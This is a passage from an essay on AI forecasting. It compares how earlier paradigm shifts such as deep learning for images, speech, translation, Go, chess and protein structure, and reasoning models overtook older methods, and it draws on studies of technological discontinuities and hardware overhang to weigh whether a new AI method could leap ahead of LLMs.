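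The field switched almost at once. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet, and nearly all did in 2014. The old methods lasted a little longer on the harder task of finding and outlining every object in a picture, where the 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to rescore the results.

### Speech recognition

The two main parts of a speech recognizer in the 2000s were a hidden Markov model, which tracked the order of sounds, and a Gaussian mixture model, which scored how well each short slice of audio fitted each sound. Researchers had tried replacing the Gaussian mixture model with a neural network since about 1990. The hardware and training methods of the time limited them to one layer of learned features, and the gain was too small to challenge the established method, according to *Deep Neural Networks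 for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Neural networks remained in use mainly as a source of extra input for conventional systems.

In 2009 researchers at the University of Toronto tried a deeper network on a small standard test of recognizing individual speech sounds, and its error rate was 23.0%. Conventional systems with ordinary training had error rates of 25.6% or more, but one with a more refined training method had a rate of 21.7%, and the best had a rate of 20.0%. So the new method was ahead of a plain version of the old one but behind a well-tuned version. *Summary and Future Directions* (2016), a book chapter by speech researchers at Microsoft, says they saw promise in it anyway, partly because the network made different kinds of mistakes.

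Microsoft and the Toronto students tried the same design on voice search in early 2010. It got 37.3% of words wrong, again between the two versions of the old method, which got 39.6% and 36.2% wrong. They then had the network identify each sound together with its neighbors, as the old method already did, instead of on its own. The error rate fell to 30.1%, or 17% fewer mistakes than the better version of the old method. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of a project that starts to work after somebody supplies one technical trick, though this method was nearly competitive before the trick.

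Few people paid attention to the new result, because neural networks had failed to beat conventional systems in the mid-1990s and the result came from an internal dataset with at most 48 hours of training audio. That changed in September 2011, when a Microsoft team published results on Switchboard, a public test made of recorded telephone conversations. The team's network got 16.1% of the words wrong, about a third fewer than the 23.6% for a conventional system trained on the same 309 hours of audio.

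The size of the network's lead depends on which comparison from the opening section one uses. With equal data and a single pass over the audio, the network was much more accurate. Hinton and colleagues also list a conventional system with an error of 17.1%, close to the network's, but that system had nearly seven times as much training audio, adapted to each speaker and processed the recordings several times. The Microsoft chapter gives 14.5% for the best conventional system, which would put the network of 2011 slightly behind. In 2012, IBM researchers reduced the network's error to 13.3%, partly by training it with a technique that was already standard for conventional systems.

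Companies started to adopt the method right after the Switchboard result. A simple implementation was too slow for a live product, because a processor core needed 3.89 seconds to evaluate the network for each second of speech. Within months, Google engineers had cut this to 0.21 seconds, a speedup of nearly 20 times. Byrnes guesses that optimization gives LLMs a similar gain over a hasty first version. By 2012 neural networks had reduced word errors by 33% on Switchboard and 23% on Google's voice input, but by only about 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news. The networks replaced only one part of the old system, which kept its hidden Markov model throughout.

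### Machine translation

Phrase-based systems, which translate short runs of words and assemble them into sentences, dominated machine translation when neural networks arrived. Google Translate had used them since 2006. Researchers had tried to train a single network to translate whole sentences, with limited success, and had used small networks to improve parts of phrase-based systems.

The modern version appeared in 2014. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one LSTM to read an English sentence and another to write it in French. They measured quality by BLEU, a score that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with one by a human. Here are their results beside those of the phrase-based systems:

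| System | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|
| One LSTM | 26.2 |
| One LSTM, input words in reverse order | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five LSTMs combined, input reversed | 34.8 |
| LSTMs choosing among the baseline's translations | 36.5 |
| Best existing system | 37.0 |

The neural networks beat an ordinary phrase-based translation system but lost to the best one. Reversing the input sentence, which takes no extra computation, closed more than half of the gap between a single network and the phrase-based baseline. Using the networks to rank 1,000 candidate translations from the baseline worked better than either system alone. This is a clear precedent for Greenblatt's expectation that developers will mix a new method with the old one to get useful results early.

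*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that the first neural system to beat the best phrase-based one did so by only 0.5 BLEU. That win on a public benchmark did not settle which approach was better. Neural systems had been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially on the very large datasets behind the best public translation services, because they were so slow to train. They also handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Until engineering removed it, the neural systems' disadvantage was largest at the scale where phrase-based systems were already in use, the opposite of what happens with a method that improves faster with compute.

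*Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that human judges at a 2016 translation contest found neural systems significantly better than phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions with a neural entry. Google announced a neural system in September 2016, and Le and Schuster (2016) called it the largest improvement in quality to date in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. Wu and colleagues found that it made 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based product on isolated simple sentences. Within about two years, the neural systems' lead had grown from half a point on a benchmark to a large advantage in practice.

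*Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) reports that the project started in September 2015 and had its first results on production data in February 2016. The team expected to take three years to launch but took 13.5 months. By August 2017 Google had moved 97 languages to the neural system. One obstacle was speed. The system at first took ten seconds to translate a sentence, but better algorithms and Google's specialized chips reduced this to 0.2 seconds in two months.

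### The Transformer

In June 2017, two months before Google finished rolling out its new LSTM translation system, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which would replace LSTMs in translation. There was no public period in which the complete design performed worse than LSTMs. Its main ingredient was older. Attention, the mechanism that lets the network look back at any word of the input, had been used as an addition to LSTM translators since 2014, and Google's new system used it too. The Transformer kept attention and removed the LSTM.

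*Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that Google's best LSTM system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.30 BLEU from English to German and 41.16 from English to French. The large Transformer scored 28.4 on German, about two points higher. Before the Transformer, the German record had risen that year to less than a tenth of a point above Google's score. On French, the first version of the Transformer paper reported 41.0, slightly below the LSTM combination, and a later version reported 41.8.

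The savings in compute were more striking than the scores. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates that the small Transformer took 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP to train, or 12 hours on eight GPUs, and it still beat every earlier system on German. Google's combination of LSTMs took 1.8×10²⁰ FLOP, about 55 times as much, partly because it required training several networks instead of one. A single LSTM system took 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, seven times as much as the small Transformer, and scored almost three points lower. It would have needed far more than seven times the Transformer's compute to match its score, so these ratios fit reasonably well with the roughly 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017 budgets.

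Researchers switched to the Transformer over the following year or two. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were Transformers, and they soon had the best scores on most language benchmarks. The Transformer reached products more slowly. In December 2017 Schuster listed models built only on attention under future research, and Google Translate began to use a hybrid of a Transformer and an older type of network around 2020. An outsider who followed translation products would have noticed the Transformer about three years late.

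### Go

Researchers had trained neural networks to play Go since the 1990s, but the strongest programs of the early 2010s were based on search. To choose a move, they played thousands of fast, partly random games to the end and counted the wins. These programs had reached the level of strong amateurs. Neural networks became competitive in 2014, when two groups trained them to predict the moves of human experts. One of these networks won 97% of its games against GNU Go, an older program, without searching ahead.

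DeepMind combined the two approaches in AlphaGo (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The researchers trained its first network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved it through self-play, trained a second network to judge who was winning, and used both to guide a search. AlphaGo therefore began by imitating people, and it kept the search method of earlier Go programs.

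The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It was 961 Elo points above the best commercial program, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every loss. In October 2015, the version that ran on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" describes this as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

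A month after the Fan Hui match, and before DeepMind announced it, two researchers at Facebook described a program that also combined a neural network with search and played at a good amateur level. A weaker version did exist, then, as Christiano's argument predicts. But DeepMind's program was much better and hardly anyone knew about it, so the public saw a jump. Within about a year and a half, the other leading programs were also using deep networks.

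In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, starting from random moves and playing only itself. They also trained an identical network to predict human moves. That network was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had passed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. This experiment fits well with Byrnes's account of imitation as a quick start with a low ceiling. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which let the program generate unlimited practice, and most intellectual work has neither.

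By Greenblatt's reading of the published curve, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of training, a less than threefold increase in compute. But he warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, because the network's size stays fixed and may suit only the end of the run. He therefore estimates that the climb from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as it has for frontier models, that increase would take between 2.3 and 3.8 years. A developer who already had the chips could make the climb in one run, as DeepMind did.

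### Chess

In chess, neural networks eventually won, and the incumbent engines then adopted them. Before that, they had trailed for two decades. NeuroChess, from 1995, lost most of its games to an ordinary program. Giraffe, a network-based program from 2015, played at the level of an international master, hundreds of Elo points below the best engines. Those engines, already far better than any human, searched tens of millions of positions a second and evaluated each one with formulas that programmers had tuned by hand for years.

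DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. It used the same approach as AlphaGo Zero and overtook Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, after four hours of training. The four hours are a little misleading, because about 5,000 specialized chips were generating practice games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

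Critics objected that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, and DeepMind held a longer match under conditions closer to a tournament's. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws for AlphaZero. That score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, compared with 100 in the first match. The lead was modest, given that Stockfish was gaining tens of points a year. The same method had beaten its rivals in Go by a wide margin, but it was only slightly ahead in chess, where the incumbent had more engineering behind it and draws limit how much a better player can win.

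AlphaZero never went on sale, but volunteers built an open version called Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a major engine championship in 2019. In 2018 the programmer Yu Nasu had designed a small neural network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, that a conventional engine could run quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's developers added a network of this kind in August 2020. They kept the fast search but replaced most of the handwritten formulas for judging positions, and Stockfish gained 80 to 100 Elo points in early tests.

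Stockfish has mostly stayed on top since then, and by 2024 its developers had removed the handwritten formulas entirely. They had trained the first networks on positions scored with those formulas. Measured by the strength of the best available engine, the change of paradigm looked like a fairly ordinary year of progress. LLMs could absorb a challenger in the same way if its best part works inside an LLM, though Byrnes denies that the important part will.

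### Protein structure

As in speech, neural networks spent years as a component of the older method for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain is a famous problem in biology. Every two years, research groups test their methods in a contest called CASP on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Neural networks had contributed to such predictions since the late 1980s. By 2016, several groups used deep networks to predict which parts of a chain end up close together, then gave those predictions to conventional software that assembled the structure.

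DeepMind first entered the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018, at CASP13, with AlphaFold. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold produced highly accurate structures for 24 of the 43 targets in the hardest class, while the next best group managed 14. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who works on the same problem, estimated that the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, or four years of progress in two. Academic groups were using similar ideas, and AlphaFold was a better-built version of an approach that experts could anticipate.

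The larger jump came two years later. For CASP14, DeepMind redesigned the system so that a single network produced the structure directly. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By the 2022 contest, most of the leading groups had built their methods on AlphaFold, whose code DeepMind had released in 2021.

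In this case, the first win gave warning. Anyone who saw the 2018 result could tell that a rich company had entered a small academic field and was improving quickly, two years before the method became good enough to change how biologists work. Christiano explains AlphaGo in a similar way.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models belong to the incumbent paradigm, but they are the most recent test of how a change in training affects the trend. They did not start far behind, because developers built them from the best LLMs available. The idea was already a few years old. By 2022, researchers had shown that LLMs solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and that training them on their own successful attempts helps.

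OpenAI's o1 was the first big success in training language models to reason. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition for school students, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's best earlier model, solved 12%. But human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. A new method can therefore start far ahead on one task and level or behind on another, even when it inherits everything from the old one.

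The jump was also much smaller on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This was about 22 minutes for the early version of o1, 39 for the full version, and 28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from October 2024 without the new kind of training. It would be hard to identify the change of method from these figures alone.

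Rivals copied the approach faster than in any of the older cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model with a full description in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, and Google, Anthropic and xAI had their own reasoning models by the end of February.

Most analyses suggest that the trend accelerated. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. Faisal reports that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months by November 2026, which raised yearly growth from roughly threefold to tenfold. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before.

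It is harder to say how much of this is due to reasoning. Epoch estimates that progress sped up five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, though such dates are imprecise. Developers were also spending much more money, and AI had started to help with their research. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Still, the result looks more like the bend that Christiano expects from a change of method than like a jump, because the pace of progress on these measures roughly doubled and stayed high.

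### Counting the cases

| Case | Position before the win | First clear win | Margin over the best rival | Time for the field to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Behind for over 20 years | 2012 | Wide | 1–2 years |
| Speech | Behind for about 20 years | 2010–2012 | Wide with equal data, narrow against the best system | 1–2 years |
| Translation | Behind, after failed early attempts | 2014–2016 | Narrow at first | 2–3 years |
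| Transformer | Main ingredient already part of LSTM systems | 2017 | Wide for German, narrow for French | 1–2 years |
| Go | Behind for about 20 years | 2015 | Wide | 1–2 years |
| Chess | Behind for over 20 years | 2017 | Narrow | About 3 years, by merger |
| Protein structure | Component of older systems | 2018 | Wide | 2–4 years |
| Reasoning models | Built on the best LLMs | 2024 | Wide in mathematics, narrow in software | Under 1 year |

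In five of the eight cases, the new method spent years behind the old one. In the other three, it grew out of the systems it replaced or improved. None began as an unknown method that was ahead of everything. The size of the first win is weaker evidence for gradual change. The margin was wide in three cases, narrow in two, and wide or narrow depending on the comparison in the other three.

Neural networks were behind for long periods, but this is poor evidence that the world would get a long warning, since during most of those years nobody could have told that they were about to win. A more useful measure is the time between the first result that came close to the incumbent and the first that clearly beat it. This was one to three years in speech, up to two in translation and about one in Go. Image recognition had no such period, because nobody had entered a deep network before AlexNet. These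 times make Byrnes's two years look like a reasonable estimate of how fast a method can go from nearly competitive to ahead. But he expects the method to become superintelligent in that time, and the historical systems only became the best at one task.

Large companies supplied the money and chips in most of the cases. AlexNet is the only case in which a small university team beat everyone else without such help, although the first Transformers also needed very little compute. This pattern favors Greenblatt's expectation that a rich developer will be the first to make a new method work well. But it may reflect who employed the best researchers after 2012 more than what the methods required.

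The eight cases are also less independent than they look in the table. Six are deep learning spreading to one field after another, and the last two are refinements of it. After AlexNet, researchers in other fields had good reason to try deep networks, and they could reuse the software and GPUs. A challenger to LLMs would be in the position of neural networks before 2012, so AlexNet and speech recognition are probably the closest comparisons, and the other six cases deserve less weight.

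The largest problem is selection, because the table includes only methods that eventually won. *Summary and Future Directions* lists several other types of network that researchers proposed for speech in the same years, such as deep stacking networks and deep tensor networks. It describes them as better in theory than most of the basic designs, but few people explored them and they never became mainstream. A similar list for the whole of AI would be very long. The table can therefore show how successful challengers behaved, but it can't show how likely a given challenger is to succeed. A method counted as a failure can also succeed later. Neural networks for speech recognition would have been counted as one in 2005.

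## What do other technologies show?

AI's history offers few independent cases, but researchers have collected broader samples from other technologies. The two most useful studies look at how often progress jumps, and at whether new technologies were better or worse than the old ones when they first went on sale.

### How often does progress jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the strength of chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at that rate, so the machine arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years,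 and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
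| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
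| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They started from about 90 suggestions, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). In a separate count of 50 technologies, Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12, or 24%. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50.

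Most of the jumps were also in features that nobody wanted for their own sake. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, and 73 of them were in 16 trends that each track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six other trends more closely measure how well a product does its job, and these had only two jumps, neither of them large. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how some of the record-breakers performed in use. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

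Jumps in progress and sharp changes in its rate often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In this sample, a jump was often the first sign of a faster trend, though Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether to expect a jump or a change in rate from AI.

### Above or below at the first sale

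In *Demystifying Disruption*, a 2010 working paper published in a journal in 2011, Sood and Tellis tested directly whether new technologies start out worse than existing ones. They tracked all 36 technologies that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, computer memory, printers, display monitors, recorded music, painkillers and data transfer. As in their 2005 paper, they define a technology by its scientific principle, so all fluorescent lamps count as one technology and all LEDs as another. For each market they chose one main measure of performance, such as light per watt or dots per square inch, and compared each new technology with the best existing one in the year it went on sale.

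Of the 36, 47% entered below the existing technology and 53% entered above it. Whether this counts against the rule that new technologies start behind depends on the starting date. Sood and Tellis measure from the first sale, and they note that the underlying principle had often been known in laboratories for years or decades by then. Companies also have little reason to sell something that is worse in every way. The technologies that entered above may therefore have been behind for a long time before they went on sale.

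The result also depends on ignoring price. Close to 90% of the new technologies cost more than the technology they challenged, whether they initially performed better or worse. When Sood and Tellis repeated the printer analysis using resolution per dollar, four of the five technologies started behind. Similarly, an AI system that did better work than an LLM but cost 50 times as much to run could be ahead on quality but behind on quality per dollar.

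Going by the paper's percentages, only about six of the 17 technologies that started behind later overtook the leader. Some of the rest may need more time, though Sood and Tellis found that technologies from before 1960 overtook less often than later ones, even though they had had longer to do so. Seven markets is a small sample, as they acknowledge, and four of the seven are consumer electronics.

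### S-curves, disruption and sailing ships

Two popular theories of technological change say that a new technology starts behind the one it replaces. Richard Foster, a management consultant, argued in 1986 that each technology follows an S-curve. Progress is slow while people work out the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its physical limits. The next technology starts low on its own curve, and established companies fail if they keep improving the old one for too long. If AI followed this pattern, a new paradigm would start out weaker than LLMs and overtake them once their progress had leveled off.

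Sood and Tellis found that most of the technologies they studied improved in spurts between long periods of no progress, rather than following an S-curve. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model of this pattern called Step and Wait. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, lost the lead in efficiency to arc lamps, stagnated for almost 20 years and then took the lead back. This was one of four cases in which rivals overtook each other more than once. A plateau in LLM progress would therefore be weak evidence that LLMs had reached their limit.

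Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account in 1997. In his theory of disruption, a new technology starts out worse than the old one on the measure most customers care about but better on another. Early LCD screens, for example, had lower resolution than cathode-ray tubes but took up much less space. A small group of customers buys the new technology for that advantage, and their money pays for improvements. Meanwhile, the old technology becomes better than most people need. The new one then only has to become good enough on the main measure for ordinary customers to switch, and the established companies, which had dismissed it as inferior, notice too late.

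Critics say that the theory is partly circular, because people tend to call a technology disruptive only after it has disrupted something, and that Christensen chose cases that fit. Data from Sood and Tellis support part of the theory. New technologies almost always offered something extra that appealed to a niche, and the cheaper ones were more likely to win. But only 12% of those that initially performed worse than the old technology were cheaper than it. Established companies introduced slightly more than half of them, which suggests that a challenger to LLMs could well come from a company that already sells them.

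A challenger gives more warning if it has a niche. A method that could learn from very few examples, or run on very little power, might find paying customers while it was still much worse than LLMs at most things. Byrnes expects the new method to have almost no such customers. In that case, it wouldn't go through the long period of improvement in a small market that Christensen describes.

Competition from a challenger may also make the incumbent improve faster. Historians call this the sailing ship effect, after the idea that sailing ships got much better in the 19th century once steamships began to compete with them. This effect would keep a challenger behind for longer. For example, a challenger that is behind LLMs by a factor of 10 and gains on them by a factor of 3 each year needs 2.1 years to catch up. If the competition makes LLMs improve by an extra factor of 1.5 each year, the challenger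 gains by a factor of only 2 each year and needs 3.3 years.

The sailing ship effect, in which a new rival spurs improvements to an older technology, is hard to prove. Some scholars, including John Howells and Sandro Mendonça, doubt that it explains even the improvements to sailing ships. Shipbuilders had other reasons to improve them, such as competition with each other and cheaper iron. Similarly, the comeback of gas-discharge lamps doesn't show that a rival caused their late improvement. LLM companies are already racing each other with all the money they can raise, so a new rival might not make them work much harder. They might also respond by adopting the rival's method.

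### Nuclear weapons, solar cells and airplanes

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that was far ahead of its predecessors from its first use. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Fission releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a small, weak atomic bomb and gradually enlarge it.

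An AI Impacts essay, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that physics only partly explains why the first atomic bomb was so effective. The first version of almost any major invention is close to useless. The laser had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources as the bomb had over TNT, yet the first laser wasn't much use, because researchers could build one cheaply and improve it later. The Manhattan Project had very little uranium and plutonium, needed secrecy and was in a hurry, so its scientists solved the practical problems before they tested anything. Otherwise, the essay suggests, their first device would probably have been worthless as a weapon, perhaps because it was too big for an airplane to carry.

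One commenter objected that producing the fissile material was the hardest part, and that anyone with enough of it had a devastating weapon. Even Little Boy, the simple and inefficient bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Both explanations could be right, because physics fixed the size of the jump in explosive power, and the price of the material explains why no useless prototype came first. There may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar, where AI Impacts found no clear improvement.

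Solar cells took the opposite path. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical one in 1954. It turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity and was too expensive for ordinary use. Satellites, which can't refuel, provided a first market from 1958, and prices then fell for half a century before solar power could compete widely with coal and gas. Because solar cells have no critical mass, a panel that is half as good still produces half as much electricity. That is worth something to a buyer with no alternative, so sales of each generation of weak panels helped to pay for the next.

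Airplanes combined the two patterns. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross nonstop, and by the time one did, in 1919, planes were fast enough that it flew at four times the liners' record speed. To people who followed only Atlantic crossings, this was more than three centuries of progress at the ships' earlier rate in a single day, although planes had been improving steadily for 16 years.

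Long-range missiles were even less likely to raise crossing speeds gradually. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. The fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' record of crossings flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone who compared the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted this jump. A new technology can therefore trail for years and still produce a jump on the measure most people watch, if it has to pass a threshold before it counts on that measure.

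### How much of this applies to AI?

The AI Impacts study is too coarse to rule out the jumps that matter most in AI. It counts only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, so it excludes AlexNet and would also exclude Greenblatt's two-year leap. At Redwood Research's rate of 16-fold a year, ten years of AI progress is a factor of about a trillion. The rarity of 100-year jumps makes a surprise as large as nuclear weapons less likely, but it is weak evidence about whether a method could put its owner two years ahead of everyone else.

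The size of the field, which Christiano stressed, is a better reason to expect gradual progress. AI Impacts considered several arguments that AGI would be an exception to the usual pattern and found them uncompelling, though not decisively so. Rohin Shah thought Sempere's 24% should fall to perhaps 5% for AI, before allowing for the chance that this whole way of reasoning is wrong. He argued that AI is 60 years old, that it has no equivalent of newly discovered physics, and that a jump right around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. Byrnes would reject the second argument because he thinks the brain's algorithm is such a discovery.

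Software also spreads much faster than anything in these samples. Sood and Tellis found that a company selling the new technology took the lead in its market about ten years after the technology itself pulled ahead. Those companies had to build factories and persuade customers to replace equipment. An AI company can copy a trained model in minutes and offer it to its existing users the same day, and rivals matched the first reasoning model within months. So even if a new AI method trails for as long as solar cells did, the world may have far less time to adjust once it pulls ahead.

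Some abilities may have something like a threshold. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of such projects. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Customers who care only about finished projects would see a useless system become a good one, while its developers would see a modest improvement in the success rate per step, which they had been tracking. This resembles the airplane more than the bomb. It would be more like the bomb if each attempt were so expensive that developers skipped the weak versions, but small AI experiments are cheap, as small laser experiments were.

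Another commenter on the AI Impacts essay rejected the use of history altogether, arguing that anyone can find a smooth curve or a jump by choosing the right measure and period. In the early 20th century, the measured masses of uranium and its fission products would have been a better guide to the power of a nuclear bomb than any chart of explosives. But nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for a learning algorithm, so predictions of how a new paradigm would arrive have to rely partly on analogies.

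## Could a new method use the chips already built?

Most of the technologies in those historical studies needed new factories or equipment before they could spread. A new AI method might need neither, because companies have already filled data centers with chips for LLMs. If it runs on the same chips and needs far fewer of them than already exist, there is a hardware overhang, and its developers can scale it up as soon as they get the chips. Similarly, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the World Wide Web spread quickly in the 1990s because many homes and offices already had computers connected to modems or networks.

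The leapfrog claim depends heavily on this overhang. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. If a new method needed its own data centers or chips, outsiders could see them being built. An overhang removes the construction delay, and would also let a newly trained system run as a huge number of copies almost at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the chips that exist by then to be enough to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed.

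### The stock of chips

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the chip AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by the number of 8-bit operations they can do per second at their peak, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. These peaks are theoretical, and real performance varies.

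Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. About 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year, tripling the total. Sales, measured in computing power, have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, buyers would add another 33 million, bringing the total above 50 million.

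The largest known data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably above 10²⁷ FLOP, but companies rarely publish these figures.

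### How much computing does a brain do?

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. One counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying very roughly 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

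A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Ajeya Cotra used this figure in her 2020 forecasts as the "lifetime" estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level mind. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed gives lifetime estimates from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Greenblatt's figure of 3×10²³ FLOP corresponds to about ten years of life at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, while Byrnes's guess of 2×10²² FLOP is near the bottom of the range.

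These are estimates of the compute needed to run the brain's learning algorithm once, for someone who already had it. Evolution had to find the algorithm first, and Cotra estimated that repeating that search would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Having enough compute for a lifetime doesn't help much without the algorithm. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020, roughly Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime, but it was clearly less capable than a human.

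Counting operations also leaves out memory. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections needed one byte, storing them would take 100 terabytes, more than 1,200 H100s can hold. A gaming GPU has a few tens of gigabytes at most. Byrnes can be right about the single GPU only if the algorithm stores what a person knows thousands of times more compactly than one byte per connection.

### Training runs per month

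An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Large training runs typically get about 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴, so one H100 does about 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days (2.6 million seconds). The rest of the table follows by division. The last column uses the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, most of which should be running by now.

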